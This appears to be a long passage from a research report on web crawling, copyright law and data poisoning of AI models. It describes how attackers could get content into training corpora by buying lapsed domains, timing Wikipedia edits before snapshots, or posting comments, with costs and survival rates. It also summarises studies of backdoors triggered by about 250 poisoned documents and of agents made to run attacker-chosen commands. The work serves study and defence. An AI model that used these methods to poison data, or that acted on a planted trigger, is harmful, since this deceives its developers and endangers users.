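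Some news publishers are becoming stricter about crawlers. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that since May 2026 the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, has barred every crawler it has not specifically approved. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now bar crawlers by default.

### Why the best publishers may leave first

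Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, offers an economic explanation. In this model a publisher of quality θ, between 0 and 1, can stay open to crawlers or close. An open publisher earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the value of full search traffic and e is the share of that value which AI search engines keep by answering readers directly. A closed publisher earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the value of alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ is a fixed cost of closing. The publisher stays open as long as

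r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ.

Suppose r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.2. Every publisher stays open until the engines keep more than 60% of the value. If the engines keep 80%, a publisher of quality θ earns 0.2θ if it stays open and 0.6θ − 0.2 if it closes, so those with quality above 0.5 close. The highest-quality publishers close first because the gain from closing grows with quality, while the cost of closing is the same for everyone.

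This is a theory about AI search, and Peyronnet does not fit it to data. It also leaves out publishers who do not need traffic, including attackers.

Blocking AI crawlers may also lose publishers more visits than they expect. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers at various times from mid-2023. Within six weeks of blocking, their weekly visits had fallen by about 7% relative to publishers that had not blocked them by then. Data on human browsing alone showed a similar drop, though the estimate was less precise. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024, so the best sources may not keep withdrawing from crawls indefinitely.

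### How much the mix changes

Suppose half of reputable sites and 5% of misinformation sites block a particular crawler. The crawler can still reach 50% of the reputable pages and 95% of the misinformation pages, so the ratio of misinformation to reputable pages rises by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. If misinformation made up 1% of the pages before the blocking, it would make up about 1.9% afterwards. With one page from each site on Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' lists, misinformation's share would rise from 17% to 29%.

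The same calculation with measured rates gives similar results for 2025, but very little effect two years earlier.

| Crawler, date and source | Reputable sites barring it | Misinformation sites barring it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot, September 2023 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 4.8% | 1.0% | 1.04 |
| CCBot, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 48.3% | 3.1% | 1.87 |
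| GPTBot, September 2023 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 16.3% | 2.2% | 1.17 |
| GPTBot, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 52.5% | 4.8% | 2.01 |
| GPTBot, September 2025 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti; high against low factual reporting) | 55.4% | 3.7% | 2.16 |

In the worked example, blocking cuts the number of misinformation pages the crawler reaches by 5% but raises their share of the crawl. If a model's behaviour depends on the number of bad documents rather than their share, the factor of 1.9 matters only when the developer replaces the lost pages with more of what is left.

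Misinformation is also only a proxy for poison, since most misinformation sites are written for people. A site built to mislead models would presumably never block a crawler, which would make the factor 2.0. But an attacker who plants comments on other people's reputable sites would lose the half that block crawlers. Strangers can post most easily on forums and social media, which Longpre and colleagues found are closing to crawlers.

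The figure of 1.9 also depends on four assumptions that are all false in practice: that every site has the same number of pages, that crawlers always obey robots.txt, that developers do not license blocked pages, and that they do not filter what they collect.

**Equal pages.** Large sites block more often than small ones. If the half of reputable sites that block held 80% of all reputable pages, only 20% of those pages would remain open, and the factor would be 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. However, a blocked publisher's text may still be available on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, to remove every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, but the share of documents with a long passage that also appeared on the New York Times website fell only from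 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

The factor assumes that crawlers fully comply with robots.txt. If they copied half of the pages they were asked to leave alone, it would fall to 0.975 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3. If they ignored robots.txt, the mix of pages left to crawl would not change. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. But Deck reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, has used undeclared crawlers to get round it, and Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign*, describes the same problem at a local news outlet in California.

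Old crawls also weaken the effect, because Common Crawl follows the rules in force on the day it visits. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that barred Common Crawl by August 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a stricter policy for a Swiss open model, in which the developers also discard copies from earlier crawls if a page's owner opts out. This policy pushes the factor back towards 1.9. So a law with no opt-out, like Japan's, could leave developers with a better mix than the EU's rule for commercial mining, at least where publishers rely on robots.txt and do not actively block crawlers.

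The factor assumes that developers license none of the blocked pages. A developer that licensed a fifth of the blocked reputable pages would bring it down to about 1.6. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. The mix of pages therefore differs between developers, and is likely to be worst for those who depend on Common Crawl and cannot pay for anything else.

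The factor of 1.9 assumes no filtering. A filter that removed 60% of misinformation pages and 20% of reputable ones would reduce it to 0.95, cancelling the effect of blocking, while one that removed equal proportions of both would leave it unchanged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no sign that the educational quality of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, had declined. The share of its text scoring as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Filters still miss some obvious junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one of 36 captured pages of machine-generated nonsense from one site ended up in FineWeb.

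News from reputable outlets is also a tiny part of the text used to train models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's text from 2020 and 0.26% in its text from 2025. They do not claim that blocking caused this fall, and part of it may have come before publishers began barring AI crawlers.

A change in the mix may not affect the finished model much either. Fan and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. The models averaged 42.5% on ten general tests when trained with the blocked sites and 42.8% when trained without them. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. But the model trained without the blocked sites did worse on questions with facts altered to deceive a model, which are closer to poisoning than the general tests. Fan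 and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist falsified facts, but they did not test this separately.

### What developers would use instead

Laws that favour public data add to the risk of poisoning only if developers would otherwise train on something safer. Many would probably scrape the web anyway. Longpre and colleagues found that websites' terms of service restricted the use of 45% of the text in C4, a corpus they audited, and that most crawlers ignored such terms. Anthropic and Meta downloaded books from pirate libraries without clear legal permission. A stricter law with large penalties might change this, particularly for companies with a lot to lose, but just removing a favourable rule might not.

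Some developers would buy more data. Levendowski described IBM as a "buy-it" company that got training data through partnerships and takeovers, including one cancer-research partnership worth $50 million. More recently, OpenAI signed a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, which owns Dow Jones. As Levendowski pointed out, most newcomers cannot afford deals of this size.

Licensing edited journalism would reduce exposure to poisoning, because a stranger cannot easily publish an article in the Wall Street Journal. But developers also want conversation, technical advice and everyday language, and much of that comes from forums. Reddit, which Sag named as a source valuable enough to license, lets anyone open an account and post. Its moderators remove some bad posts, but a developer with a licence gets the same posts as a scraper, including any that an attacker planted and the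 moderators missed.

Companies with many users could train on what those users write, which Levendowski called the "build-it" model and illustrated with Facebook, but attackers can become users too. Text from web pages can also enter this data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a chatbot fetches a page for a user, the page's text may end up in the chat, and the company may later train on that chat even though the site barred its training crawler.

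Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, is harder for outsiders to influence because they cannot add documents to it directly. But the model that generates it has usually been trained on web text and may pass on some of what it learned.

Books out of copyright would be safer still, but a model trained only on them would have little information about the past century. Levendowski gives the example of an assistant that could not recognise the term "LGBTQ".

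A less favourable law would therefore probably affect developers unevenly. The largest could license more edited text and still use much of the web. Smaller ones would have to rely on whatever remained free, and if they also respected opt-outs, they would be left with the mix of text that careful publishers have been withdrawing from.

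## How outsiders get content into crawled datasets

To poison a model, an attacker has to get content into the files that a developer trains on. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers assume the attacker can already alter the training data. They found two ways to do it. An attacker can buy web addresses that a dataset already lists, or edit Wikipedia just before somebody copies it. Graf and colleagues later tested a third way, posting comments on other people's pages.

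### Why some datasets are only lists

Suppose the hobbyist's page about pruning includes a captioned photograph of an apple tree. Image models learn from millions of captioned photographs, but a published dataset often contains only the captions and the photographs' web addresses. Anyone who trains on it has to download the photographs, perhaps years after the dataset's compiler last looked at them.

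LAION, the non-profit that Robert Kneschke sued, publishes its collections in this form. Its *Questions, answered* calls them "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures to check how well they matched their captions, then discarded them.

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons why compilers publish lists: storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images behind LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion, would fill several hundred terabytes. Lists also have considerable legal advantages. When a rights holder asks LAION to remove a picture, it can reply that it stores no pictures and that the request should go to whoever hosts the file. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, note that the person who downloads the images then becomes responsible for obeying each website's terms, and may also bear the risk of poisoning. They studied CommonPool,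 a list of 12.8 billion images and captions that had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025.

With images, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to law and how much to cost. *Theia* (2026) says another image dataset, Incidents1M, consists of links because of both copyright and bandwidth. Text is a better test because it takes up far less space. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of 122 million texts from German academic websites. Its developers released only an index of addresses and descriptions, because the EU's mining exceptions are much less clear about redistributing a corpus than about mining it. *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) found a similar shift towards lists among summarisation datasets, and suggested that growing legal concerns may explain it.

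Compilers can keep copies of content where copyright is not an obstacle. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores copies of its roughly 12 million images because its maintainers understand them to be in the public domain.

So restrictions on sharing data, rather than permission to train on it, helped to create this weakness. A European researcher may copy the apple-tree photograph to analyse it but can't be sure the law allows sharing the copy, so the researcher shares its web address instead. Tarkowski and Drabczyk's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* calls for an exception that would let research institutions host, share and republish training datasets, mainly so that others can check research. Fewer people would then also have to download everything again from websites that may have changed hands.

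Language models are less exposed to this problem than image models. Common Crawl publishes the pages it has copied, and developers who start from its archives get the text as it was on the day of the crawl.

### Buying a lapsed domain

People rent domain names and have to keep renewing them. If the hobbyist stops paying, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. The dataset still pairs that address with a caption about an apple tree, so anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different things at the same address.

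To find out how much of this was possible, they looked up every domain in ten image datasets in 2022 and checked which had expired and were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. The share was higher in older datasets, reaching 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrities' faces. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had already expired by the day it came out, when $1,000 would have bought the ones hosting 0.1% of its images.

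At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. That is about 40,000 images.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how many still did. They bought six domains from each dataset, logged every request and replied with an error message. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. By this strict measure, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which they could have poisoned.

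They then tested the effect on a model without putting any harmful images online. They altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with words. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they chose one unrelated picture and used it to replace 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions contained the label. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label. A similar attack on an image generator's safety filter made the filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as indecent.

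These success rates are rough because they come from one training run with ten targets for each attack. The attacker also can't change the captions, so a label is usable only if it already appears in enough captions on domains that are cheap to buy.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. They looked for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022, so they inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images. None looked malicious. This is decent evidence against large attacks up to 2022, but a sample of that size could easily have missed a small one.

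Downloaders can choose to protect themselves if a dataset's compiler has published a hash of each image, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. LAION (2024) explains in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* that it computed hashes for LAION-5B because of their study, and that comparing hashes keeps unfamiliar images out of the revised dataset.

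But this works only for people who make the comparison. *img2dataset*, the most popular program for downloading these datasets, leaves the check off by default and recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe". Many users have a reason to leave it off, because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures, which makes them fail the check. In the dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals exactly. Text changes even more. When *RefinedGAW*'s developers tried to rebuild samples of their corpus in August 2026, they could download 36% of the web pages, and only 5% still matched the archived text exactly.

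The security conference reviewers who accepted the study complained that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the team first published its findings.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Copies avoid the problem of lapsed domains, but they also preserve whatever was on the page when someone made them. Wikipedia, for example, asks people not to crawl its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers download. Its licence lets anyone share the text, so publishing copies is legal.

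Anyone can insert a false sentence into an article, but volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, so a randomly timed edit will probably miss the snapshot. However, the snapshots follow a published schedule and copy the articles in a predictable order. In most cases, Carlini and colleagues could estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone edits the article just before then, so the snapshot contains the false sentence even if a volunteer deletes it shortly afterwards.

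Such an edit can fail because it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that somebody reverts it before the snapshot is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated both risks from past snapshots and 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, without editing anything themselves. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. They calculated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance the two risks could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

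The same calculation for 35 other language editions gave figures from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of them were easier to poison than the English edition, mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and its snapshots are easier to predict. Non-English datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which makes the problem worse for their users.

The 6.5% estimate is conservative about timing and allows only one attempt per article. But it assumes that Wikipedia does nothing to stop the attacker, and Carlini and colleagues accept that bans and editing limits would probably keep the real figure lower. In later experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,850 attempts, all within the day or so it takes to make the snapshot. Somebody would probably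 notice vandalism on that scale. The poisoned edits would still be in that snapshot, but a developer could wait for the next one.

Wikipedia is also a small target within a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. By contrast, it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018.

It is unclear whether anyone has fixed this weakness. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged it before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes, but they did not report that Wikipedia had adopted either.

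### Commenting on other people's pages

Posting comments, like those under the pruning article, is a more direct method. The attacker does not need to buy anything or get the timing right, and could target the whole web. But the attacker cannot know which comments will reach a corpus, so Graf and colleagues estimated the odds.

They split the journey into three stages and multiplied the probabilities:

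P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first stage, they searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved pages with their own, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the extracted comments were on pages that passed every filter.

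The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%. The table shows what happens to one million crawled pages at each step, assuming that the attacker posts wherever comments exist.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
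| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 overstates the work involved in the attack because it includes all the pages that have no comments, which an attacker can skip. About 4% of the comments that get posted (0.719 × 0.055) reach the corpus, so 250 inclusions would take only about 6,300 comments, a scale on which spammers have posted for years.

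Other factors make the attack harder than the formula suggests. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. Graf and colleagues also could not see whether a site's server blocks automated posting. They posted only to a test site on their own computers, because posting to real websites could have harmed the sites or their users. They started from pages that Common Crawl had already captured, so the formula leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

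The planted comments seem to have made little difference to the filters, because the filters judge whole documents. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5%, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had got through, but this did not significantly improve survival.

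The researchers compare their estimate of 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. The estimate is an upper bound, because reaching it would require the attacker to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. It also applies to only one set of filters. A developer who removes comments during extraction would stop this attack almost completely.

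This route depends on developers using pages that strangers can write on, so it is the most closely connected to laws favouring public data. A developer could still train on an article without the discussion below it.

### Why advertisements failed

Automated advertising does not work as a way to get content into Common Crawl, because the crawler saves pages before the advertisements load. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

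Some crawlers load pages as a browser would, so the researchers used one to revisit 10,000 pages. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76% contained a separate embedded page, which browsers isolate from the page around it, so the advertisement's text never became part of the main page's text. Another 5.6% of slots contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. It was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray computer code.

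The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that a publisher places on its own pages. These can appear as ordinary text, which a crawler could presumably copy. But an attacker would need a publisher to accept each one, which is much harder to do thousands of times.

### What survives rewriting

After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which could remove poison by accident. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of content in pages that had passed the filters and asked a small commercial model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

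| Planted content | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |

Rewriting crawled text tends to disrupt backdoors, which usually depend on an exact, unusual piece of text. The harmful answers planted alongside the trigger phrase survived in 70% of cases, but they don't work as the intended backdoor without the trigger. Ordinary claims in ordinary language mostly survive, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, and the rewritten version may look more trustworthy than the original comment. Propaganda is therefore more likely than a backdoor to survive in a rewritten corpus.

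### What the planted comments did to models

The experiment with invented praise for an aircraft manufacturer, mentioned earlier, was part of a larger test of how planted claims in a corpus affect models. Graf and colleagues built models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and mixed in text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies they wrote 60 examples, trained on 40 and tested with the other 20. The score is how often a model assigned the favourable statement a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped, so a model with no bias towards either company should score about 50%.

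With 0.1% of its training text poisoned, the largest model scored 71.5% after pretraining, 19 points higher than a clean model of the same size, which scored 52.5%. Fine-tuning both models on ordinary examples of helpful and safe answers reduced the difference to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

With a hundredth as much poison, or 0.001% of the training text, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it.

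The format also mattered. These results come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, which would look strange under an article about apple trees and would be easy to filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like a normal comment, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points in pretraining. This was the most realistic version of the attack, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the model's measurable preference, leaving an effect of −0.3 points.

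The result may not carry over to commercial models, which go through much more elaborate post-training. The encouraging trend with size rests on only five small models and three pairs of companies. The test also measured only a preference between two names, and a false claim about an obscure subject might last longer if post-training doesn't cover it.

The poison rates are also hard to reach through comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poison rate would require 52 million tokens, or about a million comments of the length used in the filtering test. With only 40 different texts, each would have to appear roughly 26,000 times. The Allen Institute for AI removes repeated passages when it builds Dolma 3, whereas Graf and colleagues tested only the removal of duplicate documents. An attacker could use a language model to vary the wording, but would still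 have to post about a million comments.

For a corpus the size of the Dolma 3 training mix, even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, would require about 1.2 million comments in the finished corpus. If 4% of comments survive, the attacker would have to post about 30 million. Planting 250 documents would take only about 6,300 comments at the same survival rate. A determined spammer could therefore carry out the attack if its success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but it would take a very large organisation if success depends on their share of the training data.

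## How much poison it takes to change a model

Before 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining generally assumed that the effect on a model depends on the share of its corpus that an attacker controls, not the number of poisoned documents.

### Counting in percentages

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to poison a model's pretraining data and then check whether the effect survived in the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots through post-training on clean data.

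The study tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth, belief manipulation, used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

Three of the four attacks survived. Some chatbots produced gibberish for almost every prompt that contained the trigger. Most leaked their instructions more readily than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The chatbots also tended to favour the planted products and false facts. Safety training removed the backdoor for harmful requests, although the trigger still often made the models incoherent.

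Zhang and colleagues considered it realistic for an attacker to poison 0.1% of a model's training data. They took Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the corpus behind earlier Olmo models, which gives just under 0.3%. The same calculation gives only 0.0026% for the Dolma 3 training mix, because Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of it. A fixed percentage also becomes harder to reach as corpora grow, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, developers could protect themselves by training on more text.

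The gibberish backdoor needed much less than 0.1% of the training data. It survived chatbot training at 0.001%, or one million tokens. But all of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the share of poisoned text and the number of poisoned tokens always rose and fell together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The team also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They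 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained genuine text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens.

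Souly and colleagues measured success by having each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. Models of every size finished training with increases above 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

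The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in models of all sizes. Halfway through their training, large and small models had seen the same number of poisoned documents. The large models had seen far more clean text by then, but it made little difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of texts it processes before each adjustment of its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must adjust its weights in response to poison a certain number of separate times before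 it learns the behaviour.

They then kept training these models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. With only three cases, they did not draw a general rule.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed, even with a hundred times more clean data. A dishonest contractor who writes training examples could exploit this.

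### Number or share

All the attacks with 100 documents failed and those with 250 succeeded, so the number required lay between the two and varied by at most a factor of 2.5. The amount of training text varied by a factor of 43, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the attack had required a fixed share of that text, the number of documents should have risen 43-fold too.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, but it doesn't prove that clean text has no diluting effect. The larger corpora were mostly used to train larger models, which learn more from each example, and this could have offset some of the dilution. For any single model size, the corpus varied only fourfold. Souly and colleagues allow that clean data may have a small dampening effect.

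Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did find that models memorised the same text less well when it was part of a larger corpus. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting passages from books, invented biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

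Both results may be right, because they measure different things. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model could remember a specific passage, while Souly and colleagues tested whether a model had learned a simple rule from hundreds of documents that all followed it. But *Hubble* gives a reason not to extend the figure of 250 to every model. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, while Souly and colleagues tested no more than about 40 tokens per weight.

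Graf and colleagues' experiment with praise for companies such as Boeing provides another check, because it used the same poison rates on corpora of different sizes. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the rates can be converted into amounts of poison.

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
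| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.84 million | 17.6 points |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |

When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, the larger model's preferences shifted almost four times as much as the smaller one's. When the two models were trained on roughly the same number of poisoned tokens, their preferences shifted about equally, even though the poisoned share differed tenfold. The number of poisoned tokens therefore seems to matter more than their share for this kind of belief manipulation too, at least before fine-tuning. But the larger model was again trained on the larger corpus.

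If this held for a corpus the size of Dolma 3, a shift of about 11 points would take about 5,500 comments in the finished corpus. If 4% of posted comments survived, an attacker would have to post about 140,000, rather than the 30 million needed for a fixed share of 0.001%. However, fine-tuning reduced that shift in the 709-million-weight model to 1.5 points.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the relevant quantity is still the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

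Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and as training went on, so a curve fitted to one model can't simply predict the damage to another.

The exponent a determines how much protection dilution gives. Halder and colleagues prove that if poison changes the training objective smoothly, the damage from small amounts should generally grow with the square of the share (a = 2). A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents fitted to their models were not whole numbers, so the models did not follow this pattern.

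Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples resists poison better but loses some of that information, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. The exponent depends on a number q, which is lower when extreme examples are more common. It is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the complexity of the problem, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second. They treat the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

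Extra clean text thus protects a model's general quality better than it protects against a narrow backdoor. This weakens the argument, built on Levendowski's work, that laws favouring public data could dilute poison. Souly and colleagues argue that a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant poison while the amount required stays nearly the same. That is true if developers add open web pages, which strangers can write on, but not if they add scanned books.

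### From gibberish to commands

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to create a more dangerous one in an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. Whenever a trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command the attacker chose.

Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then post-trained the models in three stages, all on clean data, and in the last stage rewarded them for completing command-line tasks.

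Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker also has to put it where the agent will read it, perhaps on a web page. An ordinary trigger occurs naturally in the target's own work, such as a certain kind of file path, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the agent is in use. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

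| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the same trigger repeatedly, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. A 92.7% rate of at least one success in 32 attempts could come from an average success rate of about 8% per attempt.

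Post-training made the backdoor more effective instead of removing it. The pretrained models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After the first stage of post-training, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% with the ordinary trigger, and it barely changed over the next two stages. Without a trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never did. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have detected the backdoor.

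How the attacker wrote the poison mattered a great deal. The results in the table come from ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the planted rule as fact. When the researchers used sample conversations instead, as Zhang and colleagues had, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-weight model fell to 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and zero with the rare one. They suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned way of responding, but doesn't remove a false claim the model has learned if nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

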